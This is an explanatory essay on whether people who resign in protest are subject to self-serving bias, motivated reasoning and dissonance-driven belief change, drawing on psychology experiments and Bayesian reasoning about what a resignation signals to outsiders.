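# Self-serving bias and motivated reasoning in people who resign in protest

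## What a protest resignation is, and what it would mean for a leaver to be biased

A protest resignation is the act of leaving a post because of an objection to what the organisation does, and saying so publicly. Josh Paul's departure from the US State Department in October 2023 is a recent example. Paul was morally opposed to the Biden administration's supply of arms to Israel, and he spent the next year explaining his disagreement in public before he launched a lobby group, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Resign from the State Department?*

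When someone resigns in protest, there are usually others who share the objection but stay in the job. Critics often accuse stayers of deceiving themselves about how much good they do from the inside. They accuse leavers of self-deception less often, though leavers have also made a hard choice, have a reputation to protect, and tell a story in which they come out well. So it is fair to ask whether leavers deceive themselves as much as stayers do, and about what.

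A protest resigner leaves over an objection and states it publicly. In a quiet departure, someone leaves over the same objection but keeps the reason private, and an ordinary change of job involves no such objection. A whistleblower discloses wrongdoing and may or may not leave, while a protest resigner leaves and need not disclose anything. Paul, for example, objected to a policy that anyone could read about in a newspaper. *Whistleblowing, or the Resistance to Institutional Wrongdoing from Within* (Bocchiola and Ceva, 2021) treats whistleblowing as resistance from inside an institution, whereas a protest resigner has stepped outside. The difference between disclosing wrongdoing and stating an objection affects how much justification each act needs. *Whistleblowing, ethics of* (Boot, 2022) points out that people often regard whistleblowing as wrongful unless something justifies it, and few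 would think that of a person who quits and gives an opinion. Journalists use the words loosely. When Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 and posted his worries about unsafe development on X, MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) described a resignation with a warning, while the headline above Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, called him a "whistleblower".

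Real exits mix these types. In *Saying Goodbye* (2016), the management researchers Anthony Klotz and Mark Bolino sorted resignations by how people carry them out. Big Think reports that they drew on accounts from 53 students and a survey of 423 people who had left a full-time job in the past year, and identified seven styles, none of which accounted for more than 31 per cent of cases. The dissertation *Is breaking up hard to do?* describes the same styles. People who resign "by the book" give notice and tell their supervisor why, while "perfunctory" resigners give notice without a reason. "Avoidant" resigners try to escape the conversation altogether. In a "grateful goodbye", employees express gratitude to their employer, and those who leave "in the loop" have already told their manager they are likely to go. Bridge burners try to do some damage on the way out, and impulsive quitters walk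 off.

This list has no category for protest because it classifies resignations by how people leave, not why. A person could resign by the book and denounce the firm days later. Klotz and Bolino open their paper with a similar case, the article in which the banker Greg Smith attacked Goldman Sachs after resigning. The Psychologist recalls that the article shocked the bank's customers. A manager may see such an exit as plain bridge burning, and will sometimes be partly right. Oregon State University's account of the research describes leaving as a chance for people who feel badly treated to "even the score." A person can resign over both a grievance and a principle. Protests can also be mistaken for ordinary exits. SHRM's *7 Ways People Quit Their Jobs* suggests that employees who give no reason may be protecting their own interests, so some perfunctory resignations probably hide objections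 that nobody outside will ever count.

### The charge against those who stay

The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the usual terms for these choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). A member of an organisation that is getting worse can leave it (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Loyalty is an attachment that delays exit and so gives complaints time to work. Managers find a complaint harder to ignore if the person making it might leave, but where leaving is easy, the people best able to complain may be the first to go. A protest resignation combines exit and voice. The leaver can no longer complain from inside or threaten to leave, but gains the freedom to speak from outside.

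James Thomson (1968), in *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, made the best-known case against staying. Thomson had worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, and wanted to explain why officials who doubted the Vietnam War had done so little to stop it. Part of his answer was the "effectiveness" trap. An official's effectiveness was a blend of training, style and connections, and colleagues could ruin him by whispering that he was losing it. Officials therefore kept quiet on the issue in front of them to have influence on a later one. But the same reasoning applies to the later issue, so an official can keep quiet for years without ever using that influence.

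The trap also discouraged resignation, because anyone who left would lose even a marginal chance of preventing something bad. Thomson thought this made it "easy to rationalize the decision to stay aboard". Colleagues also made staying easier by keeping dissenters comfortable. They encouraged George Ball, the Undersecretary of State, to act as the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam. Ball stated his objections periodically, everyone felt that the doves had been heard, and the escalation continued. Thomson admitted that he too had enjoyed being called a "favorite dove" by his White House superior.

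The description is persuasive, but it rests on one insider's memory of one government. Thomson had also left that government himself when he wrote this classic account of how stayers deceive themselves. He allowed that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left sooner. Staying to do some good is sometimes the correct choice, but Thomson objected to how easily people reached that conclusion.

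### Self-serving bias and motivated reasoning

Two ideas from psychology make the charge more exact, and both apply to leavers as readily as to stayers.

Self-serving bias is the tendency to explain events in ways that flatter oneself, such as putting successes down to ability or effort and failures down to circumstances. Amy Mezulis and colleagues pooled 266 studies of it in 2004 and found an average effect of d = 0.96, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.89 to 1.02, according to figures in an honours thesis by Coalson. The statistic d measures a difference in standard deviations, a unit of how spread out scores are. If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.96 means that the typical readiness to take credit for a good outcome exceeds about 83 per cent of the scores for readiness to take the blame for a bad one. That is large by the standards of psychology, although Mezulis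 and colleagues found a weaker bias in Eastern cultures. The average describes people in general, so applying it to people who resign is an extrapolation. A leaver might credit the resignation if the organisation later reforms and blame stubborn management if it does not, and someone who stayed and objected in a memo could explain the outcome in the same way.

Motivated reasoning is reasoning influenced by the conclusion a person wants as well as by the evidence. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Ziva Kunda (1990) distinguished two kinds of goal. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer and choose the methods of thinking that seem most appropriate, while people with a directional goal want a particular answer and choose the methods that seem most likely to produce it. People with a directional goal mostly search their memory for support. Someone who wants to believe they will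 do well academically recalls past successes more readily than failures, builds a theory about why their personality suits them to study, and doesn't notice that they also know enough to argue the other side.

In Kunda's account, however, people give up a conclusion they want if they cannot build a justification for it that would convince a dispassionate observer. If that is right, we should expect distortion mainly where the evidence is inconclusive. A leaver would find it hard to misremember a written order, but could easily misjudge what colleagues will think of the resignation or what would have happened without it. A stayer could just as easily misjudge their own future influence.

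Having to defend a resignation in public may not correct the beliefs behind it. Kunda reviewed experiments by Philip Tetlock in which people judged guilt in a simulated murder trial. Those who expected to justify their verdict to others gave less undue weight to the evidence they saw first, but only if they were told before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify it. Someone who writes an open letter after watching an organisation for five years is more like the people who were told afterwards. A mock trial is very different from a career, so these experiments give a reason for doubt but don't settle the question.

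Self-serving bias is a pattern in people's conclusions, and motivated reasoning is only one of the processes that could produce it. According to Kunda, critics in the 1970s argued that people might reach flattering conclusions without wanting to, because those conclusions fitted their existing beliefs. An engineer who has been right about safety for twenty years will expect to be right again, and may be wrong this time even if they wanted only the truth. A flattering account is therefore weak evidence of a self-interested motive.

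### Motive, belief and decision

People who call a leaver "biased" may mean any of three things. The first is that the leaver resigned partly out of resentment, ambition, exhaustion, or the wish for clean hands (to take no part in a wrong, however much or little difference one's part makes), rather than purely over the objection. The second is that the leaver misjudged the organisation or the likely effect of leaving it. The third is that leaving was the wrong decision.

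Whether a leaver's motive was pure, whether her belief was accurate and whether she was right to leave are separate questions, as an invented case shows. An engineer at a firm that makes lift brakes resigns and tells a newspaper that one model slips in freezing weather. The firm had passed her over for promotion a month earlier, and she enjoyed handing in the letter. Everything she said about the brakes matches the firm's own test logs. She was also the only employee who could hold back a shipment by refusing to sign for it, and her successor signs for the whole stock within a week. Her motive was mixed, her belief about the brakes was accurate, and leaving when she did was quite possibly a mistake. If she had not been passed over for promotion but had misread the logs, there would have been nothing wrong with her motive, but her warning would have been false.

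A newspaper reader who hears about the promotion and concludes that the brakes are safe commits a form of the *ad hominem* fallacy, since the leaver's resentment has no effect on how a brake behaves in frost. Her motive can still weaken her accusation as evidence if nobody can inspect the logs and her word is all there is. It then matters whether she would have made the accusation even if it were untrue. In the extreme case, where she would have made it either way, the accusation gives the reader no information, and the brakes are exactly as likely to be faulty as they seemed before she spoke. Her motive can never justify thinking a fault less likely than that. Once the logs are available, the reader can ignore her motive altogether.

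Whether the decision to resign was right also needs a separate argument, and much of that argument has nothing to do with psychology. The philosopher Alex Guerrero, in Michigan Public's *When is it time to have the courage to quit?* (2025), observed that officials hold powers they may use only in certain ways, so an order can be both illegal and immoral. An official who refuses such an order and resigns may have decided well even if vanity played some part. The Australian Institute of International Affairs also addresses the decision when it asks whether Paul's departure was necessarily an act of public virtue. One can answer no without doubting his sincerity or his facts.

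### Why neither side's word settles it

People are bad at judging whether their own beliefs are distorted, so asking a leaver is not a reliable way to find out. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross asked 24 Stanford students to rate, on a scale from 1 to 9, how strongly they and the average American showed each of eight biases. These included self-serving bias and reducing cognitive dissonance (the discomfort of a conflict between one's beliefs and one's actions) after a free choice. The students' mean rating was 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American. When another class compared themselves with their own classmates, the gap shrank to 5.05 against 5.85, and for dissonance reduction alone it was no longer statistically significant. The gap disappeared for procrastination and fear of public speaking, which are hard to overlook while they are happening.

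A second experiment tested whether telling people about a bias helps. Of 91 students, 79 rated themselves better than the average student at Stanford. They then read about the better-than-average effect, the tendency of most people to do this, and only 19 of the 79 accepted that their ratings had been too favorable. Some of the other 60 may have been right, since about half of any group is above the middle. Pronin and colleagues calculated that at most 46 could have been, which leaves at least 14 students who showed the bias, read about it and denied it.

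Their last experiment is the closest to the dispute between leavers and stayers. Pairs of students took a bogus test of social intelligence, and the experimenter told one student in each pair, chosen at random, that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the successful student thought the test more valid than the unsuccessful one did. Students in those 15 pairs thought the scores had influenced their partner's opinion (4.30 on a seven-point scale) more than their own (3.57). Nearly all of the difference came from the successful students, who rated the influence on their partners at 5.00 and on themselves at 3.67; the unsuccessful students rated the two about equally. So few pairs can't support a firm conclusion, but the pattern resembles what happens when someone whom an organisation has treated well puts a leaver's complaints down to bitterness.

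Pronin (2007) traced the blind spot partly to introspection. People look inward for signs of bias, find none because bias mostly works outside awareness, and conclude that they are unbiased. They also assume that they see things as they are, so they conclude that anyone who disagrees must be biased. A leaver who examines her motives and reports that she acted only on principle may be sincere, and so may a stayer who reports that he kept the job only for the good he could do. Their reports are weak evidence, though, because both would probably report the same motives even if they were wrong about them.

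Admissions are a little more useful, but people tend to make them late. Thomson wrote, after he had left, that he had shared in the wishful thinking of 1965 and 1966, when he and others told themselves that the war could not go on. By then he could see what had been wrong with his reasons for staying, but his admission doesn't help us judge his much more recent reasons for leaving.

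## How leaving can change what the leaver believes

A leaver may think less of her old employer a month after the exit than she did when she decided to go, even if she has learned nothing new about it. Cognitive dissonance theory, published by the psychologist Leon Festinger in 1957, gives a reason to expect this. People whose beliefs clash with something they have done often ease the discomfort by changing the beliefs, because they cannot undo the act.

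Ana, a hypothetical analyst at a ministry, likes her work but objects to one of the ministry's policies. Her reasons for staying and for leaving are almost evenly balanced. She resigns and tells a newspaper why. Over the next few weeks, she thinks about the colleagues, the pension and the access to ministers she gave up. These thoughts conflict with her decision to leave, and she begins to doubt it. She can't undo it, but she can come to think less of the employer she rejected, believing that her colleagues were complacent and the ministers never listened, or come to believe that life outside suits her better than she had expected. *Neuromodulation of choice-induced preference changes* describes the same sequence in choices between goods, where people feel discomfort after a hard choice and relieve it by valuing what they rejected less or what they chose more.

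A protest resignation should be especially likely to set this off, partly because it is hard to reverse. If Ana could have her old job back on Monday, she could settle her doubts by returning and would have less need to change her opinions. The more she has given up by leaving, the more she has to justify. And because she has explained herself in a newspaper, she would have to contradict herself publicly if she admitted second thoughts. All this follows from the theory, but the evidence is better for some parts of it than for others.

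### Experiments on choice, reversibility and cost

The psychologist Jack Brehm ran the original experiment in 1956. He asked 225 women to rate household appliances, let each of them choose one of two as a gift, and then had them rate the appliances again. Participants rated the item they chose higher than before and the item they rejected lower (Sharot, 2010). Brehm found a larger shift when the two appliances had started with similar ratings, which is why Ana's case is a close decision. Psychologists have commonly explained this widening gap between the ratings as dissonance reduction (Lee and Holyoak, 2023).

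A choice seems to change people's opinions of the options more when it is final. Festinger's article *Cognitive Dissonance* describes an experiment in which high-school girls rated twelve hit records before and after choosing one as a gift. Some girls knew they would receive only one of the two records they chose between, some received both, and others were uncertain about the outcome. The ratings spread apart most among the girls who knew they would get one record and lose the other.

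Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, tested reversibility more directly. They taught Harvard students to develop photographs, then had each student make two prints and give one up. Some students could swap the prints during the next few days, while for others the choice was final. Over those days, the 13 students whose choice was final grew fonder of the print they had kept, relative to the other one, than the 12 who could still swap did. The difference remained about eleven days after the choice, when no one could still swap.

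These students knew before choosing whether the choice was final, so those who couldn't go back may have chosen more carefully. To rule this out, Gilbert and Ebert ran a second experiment in which students ranked nine art posters and chose between their third and fourth favorites. The students learned only afterward whether they could exchange the poster they had picked. The 14 who couldn't exchange it then ranked it an average of 0.71 places higher, while the 15 who could showed no reliable change. Other students, asked to predict their reactions, did not expect it to matter whether they could exchange the poster. If leavers are like these students, Ana won't expect her opinion of the ministry to change just because she can't go back, so she won't guard against it.

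In 1959, Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills published the classic experiment on whether people value something more after going through something unpleasant to get it. They recruited 63 college women for a discussion group about sex. To get in, some had to read obscene words and explicit passages aloud to a male experimenter, some read much milder words, and the rest had no test. All then heard the same recording of a dull discussion about the mating behavior of animals. Women who took the severe test gave the discussion an average total rating of 97.6, compared with 81.8 after the mild test and 80.2 after no test.

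Those women went through something unpleasant to join a group, whereas a leaver makes sacrifices to get out of one. By analogy, those sacrifices should make the leaver think more highly of whatever she gained by leaving, such as a cause or new allies. It is less clear that they would lower her opinion of the employer.

The evidence on publicity is limited. Roy Baumeister and Dianne Tice examined it in 1984, but their experiments had roughly ten people per condition, according to a table in *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024). An open letter may well fix an opinion more firmly than a private one, but experiments of that size are too small to show by how much.

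The study closest to a resignation is Victor Vroom's *Organizational Choice* (1966), in which business students who were about to graduate rated possible employers before and after choosing a job. After choosing, they thought better of the employer they had accepted and worse of those they had turned down. When Vroom and Edward Deci followed up after the graduates had worked for a year, ratings of the chosen employer had fallen again, presumably because the graduates now knew what it was like to work there. A leaver has less chance of a similar correction because, although she will find out what life outside is like, she no longer sees the inside of the organisation she rejected.

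Vroom's graduates were comparing employers they had never worked for, and most had no principled objection to any of those employers. Someone who has spent five years in an organisation has a much better informed opinion of it, which is probably also harder to change.

### How the method can create the effect

In both Vroom's study and Brehm's, people rated their options, chose one, and then rated them again. In 2010, Chen and Risen showed in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that this procedure can produce the usual result even if nobody's preferences change.

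Surveys can make it look as if leaving changed people's beliefs when it did not. Suppose 100 employees all score both staying and leaving at 6 out of 10. Fifty of them have long preferred leaving, by 7 to 5, and the other fifty have long preferred staying by the same margin, but passing moods have moved each score by a point. Each employee then follows their long-held preference. When they take the survey again, mood no longer affects their scores, and the fifty leavers score leaving at 7 and staying at 5. A researcher could wrongly conclude that leaving made them think a point better of leaving and a point worse of staying.

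Adding a comparison group that makes no choice doesn't reveal the mistake. If another 100 employees with the same mixture of preferences fill in both questionnaires without choosing, half shift their ratings one way and half the other, so both averages stay at 6. The averages change only among people who chose, so the researcher concludes that choosing caused the change.

An experiment with four-year-olds had a similar flaw. Louisa Egan and colleagues found three stickers that a child seemed to like equally, had the child choose between two of them, and then offered the rejected sticker against the third. Children took the rejected sticker only 37 per cent of the time. The researchers had expected 50 per cent if preferences were stable, so they concluded that rejecting the sticker had made it less attractive. Chen and Risen pointed out that a child who picks sticker A over sticker B has probably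 preferred A all along, if only slightly. Three possible orders of preference put A above B, and in two of them the third sticker, C, also ranks above B. Stable preferences would therefore lead children to choose B over C about 33 per cent of the time, close to the 37 per cent observed.

Chen and Risen had 80 students rank fifteen art prints twice and choose between the two they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half of the students chose before the second ranking and half chose after it. Among those who chose before it, the chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places. Among those who chose after it, the prints they would later choose and reject moved apart by an average of 1.75 places, although these students had no choice to justify yet. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

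Students in that experiment had only a small chance of receiving a given print, so they may have had little to rationalise. In a second experiment, 100 students knew they would get the print they picked. The movement was 1.94 places for those who chose first and 0.94 for those who chose last (p = 0.06, just short of the usual threshold for significance). Taken at face value, these results imply that about half of the movement came from preferences the students already had, and that the other half may have come from choosing.

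Chen and Risen also offered a mathematical proof that the procedure produces this false effect under very general conditions. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, later showed that the proof is incorrect as stated, although it can be repaired for a particular case. The two experiments do not depend on the proof.

The same mistake is easy to make about resignations. Among employees who seemed undecided in the spring, those who left by the autumn probably already disliked the organisation more than they had shown. When they describe it harshly after leaving, a critic may think that leaving caused their dislike, when the dislike helped cause them to leave. Statisticians call this a selection effect, a difference between groups that comes from who enters them rather than from what happens to them there. Selection also weakens Vroom's result,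 since the graduates may have preferred the employer they chose by more than their first ratings showed.

The criticism does not apply to every experiment. Aronson and Mills assigned the severe and mild tests themselves, and Chen and Risen accept that such studies avoid the problem because everyone goes along with the assigned test. Gilbert and Ebert's poster experiment is also fairly safe, because people chose a poster before being randomly assigned to a group that could exchange it or one that could not, though its small number of participants is a weakness.

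### What survives the criticism

Three years later, Izuma and Murayama (2013) complained in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* that psychologists were still publishing studies with the uncorrected method. In a later meta-analysis, *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) statistically pooled results only from experiments free of the artefact, and concluded that choosing does change preferences.

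Some of the corrected designs use choices that can't reveal an existing preference. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* describes one in which Sharot and colleagues told participants that they were choosing between options shown too briefly to see, but showed them only dummies. Participants later liked the option they thought they had chosen more than they had before, but not when they believed that a computer had chosen for them. Johansson and colleagues (2013) asked people to pick the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the other one. Participants later gave the face they had originally rejected a higher rating for attractiveness and chose it more often, although an existing preference would have had the opposite effect.

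Choosing probably does change preferences, but the effect does not always appear. *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021) reports a large, preregistered experiment on decisions under risk that found no such effect. Leaving a job is also a risky decision, though with much more at stake than in an online experiment.

Researchers also disagree about when preferences change. Some brain-imaging work suggests that they shift while people are deciding, not afterwards. A hard choice makes people compare the options closely and notice things they had overlooked. If this happens to Ana, her opinion of the ministry may fall in the weeks before she resigns, and part of the fall may be ordinary reconsideration rather than a way to relieve discomfort.

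### Arguing for what one does not believe

Another set of experiments tests dissonance through induced compliance, in which people argue against their own opinion. Under the usual version of the theory, people who could have refused should change their attitude more, because they cannot tell themselves they were forced.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They recruited 4,898 people and analysed the answers of 3,822. Two groups of students wrote arguments for an unpopular university policy, in most places higher tuition fees. The experimenters reminded one group that they were free to refuse and simply told the other to begin. A third group suggested topics for future university committees.

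Students who received the reminder felt much freer to decline (6.50 on a nine-point scale, against 4.44), but it made no difference to their attitudes. Support for the policy averaged 2.60 out of 9 among students who were free to refuse and 2.66 among those who were simply told to write (d = -0.03). Both averages were higher than the 2.14 among students who had written about something else, and the difference between that group and the students who were free to refuse was d = 0.26. The effect in the 1983 experiment on which Vaidis and colleagues modelled theirs was d = 2.40, with ten students per condition.

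Writing the arguments therefore seems to have moved opinions a little, whether or not people felt free to refuse. Dissonance is one explanation, and students who argued for the policy reported more discomfort and conflict than those who wrote about other topics. Another is that people who spend five minutes thinking of reasons for something find some of them persuasive. Among the students who were free to refuse, the more uncomfortable ones ended up less favorable to the policy, which is not what we would expect if discomfort pushed them towards it. But strong opponents would find the task more unpleasant anyway, so this doesn't rule out dissonance.

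Supporters of dissonance theory have answered the replication. *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* reanalysed the data and found that students who argued for the policy moved towards it only if they reported feeling free. Sleegers and colleagues replied that this is a correlation, and that students with strong views might both feel less free and be harder to persuade. Other critics thought that the students who were told to write had still felt too free to serve as a good comparison group. Sleegers and colleagues found nine earlier studies in which such students had felt even freer, yet researchers had read the results as support for the theory.

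They agreed that one failed replication does not refute the theory, but warned that its flexibility makes it hard to refute. People can reduce dissonance in several ways, including by deciding that the matter was trivial. Ana might disparage the ministry, tell herself that the job had never mattered much, or insist that she had no choice. A critic who treats all of these as signs of self-justification could explain almost anything she said in the same way.

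Induced compliance is a poor comparison for most leavers, because they already believe what they argue. It fits better when a leaver exaggerates for a newspaper and then comes to believe the exaggeration.

### What the exit can explain

A resigner like Ana, who wavered until the last week, could plausibly come to think slightly worse of her employer after leaving. If Kunda is right, this change would mostly affect judgements that the evidence leaves open, such as whether her colleagues were cowardly or only cautious. But harsher language after she leaves is not enough to show that her opinion has changed, because she may have held the harsher opinion for a year and kept quiet because she needed the salary.

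If Ana wrote a memo calling the policy indefensible two years before she resigned, her resignation did not produce that judgement, though it may have added to it since. Memory for past reasons can shift, so a dated memo, complaint or message to a friend is better evidence of her earlier views than anything she recalls later. The date should be well before her final weeks, in case her opinion had begun to change while she was deciding whether to leave.

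Deciding to stay can change a person's beliefs in the same way. Suppose Ana's colleague Ben had the same objection, and his reasons for staying and leaving were as nearly equal as hers, but he kept his job. Having rejected leaving, he may come to think that people who resign are naive and that the ministry is more open to argument than he had believed. His decision is less public than Ana's and he can usually still reverse it, which, on Gilbert and Ebert's findings, should make him less inclined to justify it. But Ben's work may include writing speeches and briefings defending the policy. The students in the 39 laboratories did something similar, and their opinions moved about as far when they were told to write as when they knew they could refuse.

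## What a resignation tells outsiders, and how leavers can misjudge it

Ana resigned publicly because she wanted other people to think differently about the ministry. The signal value of a resignation is how much it should change an outsider's beliefs about the organisation. A leaver can misjudge this even if everything in her statement is true.

The engineer who resigned over the lift brakes makes a better worked example than Ana, because she made a factual claim. Suppose a newspaper reader can't see the firm's test logs and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the brakes have a serious fault. He guesses that an engineer in her position would resign and blame the brakes 30 per cent of the time if there were a fault. If there were none, he thinks she might still do so 10 per cent of the time, since engineers sometimes misread logs. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability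 in the light of new evidence, gives his new belief:

odds of a fault after the exit = odds before the exit × (probability of the exit if there is a fault ÷ probability of the exit if there is none)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable the exit is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here it is 3. A 20 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 4, so multiplying by 3 gives new odds of 3 to 4, or a probability of about 43 per cent. The reader should be much more worried than before, but should still think the brakes are slightly more likely to be sound than not.

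Then he learns about the lost promotion. He may decide that someone with that grievance would have resigned and blamed the brakes nearly as often even if the brakes were fine, say 24 per cent of the time. The ratio drops to 1.25, and his belief rises only from 20 per cent to about 24. He would reach about the same figure if he suspected her of trying to get a job with a rival.

If the two probabilities were 3 per cent and 1 per cent, the ratio would still be 3, so it doesn't matter that most engineers who found a fault would stay.

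Now suppose that another insider confirms the fault, and that he is four times as likely to do so if it is real as if it is not. For a reader who knows nothing of the lost promotion, the odds that the fault is real rise from 3:4 to 12:4, or 75 per cent. For a reader who suspects a grievance, the probability rises to about 56 per cent. But the second insider needs evidence of his own. If he only repeats what the engineer told him over lunch, he adds almost nothing. For the same reason, ten signatures on an open letter may be little better evidence than one.

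All these probabilities are guesses, and two sensible readers could choose different ones. The formula is still useful because it shows what they disagree about, which is usually how often people would resign this way when nothing is seriously wrong.

A resignation is also most useful as evidence of facts that outsiders can't check. Outsiders hardly needed Josh Paul's exit to learn about the arms supplies, which were public, but it did show that someone who knew the system well found them intolerable. An outsider might give that some weight as expert judgement, but would still have to decide whether Paul was right about the ethics.

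### Money, rank and access to the facts

Forfeited money, which people often treat as proof that a leaver means what she says, raises the likelihood ratio only if the prospect of losing it deters a larger share of would-be leavers without a serious concern than of those with one. Suppose the engineer had to give up a large bonus to leave. If that cut the probability of her exit from 30 to 15 per cent where there was a fault, and from 10 to 2 per cent where there was none, the ratio would be 7.5 and the reader's belief in a fault would rise to about 65 per cent. If it halved both probabilities, the ratio would stay at 3 and the bonus would not change what he should believe.

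In *Overlooking the Obvious*, Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013) found that judges could tell lies from truths almost perfectly when they knew a speaker's incentives and saw the speaker's behavior. But the researchers had designed an incentive that predicted lying. A newspaper reader has to guess at a leaver's incentives, which may conflict if the leaver loses a salary but gains a book contract.

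A leaver's sacrifice makes it less likely that they are lying, but does much less to rule out an honest mistake. An engineer who has misread the logs may give up her bonus just as willingly as one who has read them correctly.

Senior people tend to know more and give up more when they resign, which should raise the ratio. But they also lose power struggles, and an organisation may let them present a dismissal as a resignation, so a senior departure can easily happen without a serious problem.

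A leaver's access to the relevant facts matters more than their rank. A vice-president who has never seen the test logs, and has heard nothing from anyone who has, is about as likely to resign over the brakes whether or not they are faulty, so the likelihood ratio for his resignation is close to 1. A junior tester who ran the tests would be a much better witness. The vice-president might be the better witness on the firm's accounts.

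### What the silence of those who stay implies

Outsiders can also learn from the people who stayed. Suppose nine other engineers saw the same logs, and each had the same independent chance of resigning as the leaver, 30 per cent if there was a fault and 10 per cent if there was none. Each decision to stay then has a likelihood ratio of 70 to 90, or about 0.78. Multiplying nine of these ratios by the leaver's ratio of 3 gives about 0.31, which lowers the reader's belief in a fault from 20 per cent to about 7 per cent. On these assumptions, a single resignation is reassuring, because the reader would have expected three of the ten engineers to leave if the brakes were faulty and only one if they were sound.

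The assumptions are rarely that favorable to the firm. Colleagues may have mortgages or confidentiality agreements, or may be saving their influence for later, as Thomson described. If each of the nine had a 3 per cent chance of resigning if there was a fault and a 1 per cent chance if there wasn't, their staying lowers the reader's belief in a fault only slightly, from 43 per cent to about 38. Silence is the strongest evidence against a fault when speaking would have been easy, so an anonymous safety survey in which nobody reported one would count for more than the lack of other resignations.

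A leaver may say that many colleagues privately agree with her. She could be right, and they may be keeping quiet out of fear. But she would probably believe the same if a few friends had been sympathetic and her other colleagues merely polite, so an outsider can't take her estimate at face value.

### Why a leaver may expect too much attention

All of this assumes that outsiders notice the exit. People tend to overestimate how much others notice about them, a bias that Gilovich, Medvec and Savitsky (2000) named the spotlight effect in *The Spotlight Effect in Social Judgment*. They asked 15 Cornell students to put on a T-shirt with a large picture of the singer Barry Manilow, which most students would have been embarrassed to wear. Each student briefly entered a room where others were filling in questionnaires, then estimated how many of them could say who was on the shirt. On average, the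 students guessed 46 per cent, but only 23 per cent of the 64 observers could.

Students who watched a video of the scene gave much lower estimates, so the wearers weren't simply wrong about how observant people are. Embarrassment wasn't essential to the error. Another 15 students chose a shirt they were happy to wear, showing Bob Marley, Jerry Seinfeld or Martin Luther King, and estimated that 48 per cent of observers would identify the face, but only 8 per cent did. Gilovich and colleagues suspected that the figure was so low partly because these observers had a more absorbing questionnaire.

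The likely cause is that people start from their own experience and don't adjust enough for others not sharing it. Gilovich and colleagues had 44 more students wear a shirt showing the rapper Vanilla Ice, and asked whether they had considered any other number before giving their estimate. Of the 32 who had, 23 had thought of a higher one. A leaver who has spent six months thinking about her resignation has even more to adjust for, and may forget that most readers will spend two minutes on it.

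Wearing a shirt is very different from objecting in public. The experiment closest to a public objection used group discussions. In 42 groups, 193 students spent 20 minutes discussing the problems of American inner cities and 10 minutes drafting a policy statement, which they all had to sign. Afterwards, they expected the others to credit them with 23 per cent of the talking, and the others credited them with 21. They also only slightly overestimated how highly the group would rank them for advancing the discussion.

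The gap was larger when Gilovich and colleagues asked the students to rank the five most remarkable comments, with five points for the first and one for the fifth. Students' own comments averaged 3.93 points on their own lists and 2.76 on other people's. Even so, the students who expected to stand out mostly did. Students predicted how much the group would say they had advanced the discussion, and the correlation between these predictions and what the others actually said was 0.79, where 1 would be perfect. If leavers are like these students, they will overestimate how much attention they get but be right about whether they get any.

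A leaver also gets feedback that the students never had. She can count the articles about her resignation and see whether anyone replies, so the spotlight effect should distort her expectations before the announcement more than her beliefs a month later. She has a harder time finding out what readers concluded.

### Knowing one's own reasons

The engineer knows what she saw in the logs, and she may be sure that she would never have blamed the brakes if the results had been clean. If she puts the probability that she would have done so at 1 per cent, her exit has a likelihood ratio of 30, and she will expect the reader's belief to rise from 20 per cent to about 88 per cent. The reader who suspects a grievance only goes up to 24 per cent. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, but she may well think he is being obtuse. Her 1 per cent could also be too low, because of the bias blind spot.

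A related error is the illusion of transparency, in which people overestimate how well others can detect their internal states. In experiments reported in *The illusion of transparency* (1998), liars overestimated how detectable their lies were, and people thought their disgust was more obvious than it was. The review *The Spotlight Effect and the Illusion of Transparency* attributes both biases to people anchoring on their own experience.

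Someone who resigns in protest wants other people to see her reasons, so studies of people trying to communicate are more relevant than studies of people trying to hide something. Van Boven, Gilovich and Medvec (2003) found that experienced negotiators trying to convey some of their preferences overestimated how well their partners could discern them. The online essay *Illusion of Transparency* describes an experiment in which speakers said something aloud and thought listeners understood what they meant 72 per cent of the time. The true figure was 61 per cent. People who overheard the explanation expected 56 per cent.

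Outsiders may understand a leaver's reasons and still not believe them. In three experiments using a game in which players lied or told the truth, students overestimated how many of the other players would believe them when they told the truth. They did not make the corresponding mistake when they lied, which is hard to reconcile with the 1998 results. An honest leaver is in the position of the truth-tellers, though players in such a game have reason to suspect everyone.

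She can do something about this by pointing readers to a date, a document or a test result that they can check for themselves.

### Evidence that people underestimate their influence

Vanessa Bohns, who studies social influence at Cornell University, has found an error in the opposite direction. In the experiments she reviews in *(Mis)Understanding Our Influence Over Others*, participants predicted how many strangers would agree to requests such as lending a phone or filling in a questionnaire, then made the requests. They asked more than 14,000 strangers in all, and on average underestimated compliance by 48 per cent. Bohns and Flynn (2013) report in *Underestimating Our Influence over Others at Work* that participants also underestimated compliance when they asked people to vandalise a library book, which many people did while protesting that they were uncomfortable.

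Bohns attributes this error to the person asking not appreciating how awkward it is to say no. Like the spotlight effect, it is a failure to take the other person's perspective, but it makes people too pessimistic about whether others will say yes. In *For a dollar, would you…?*, Bohns, Newark and Xu found that the error shrinks when the person asking offers money.

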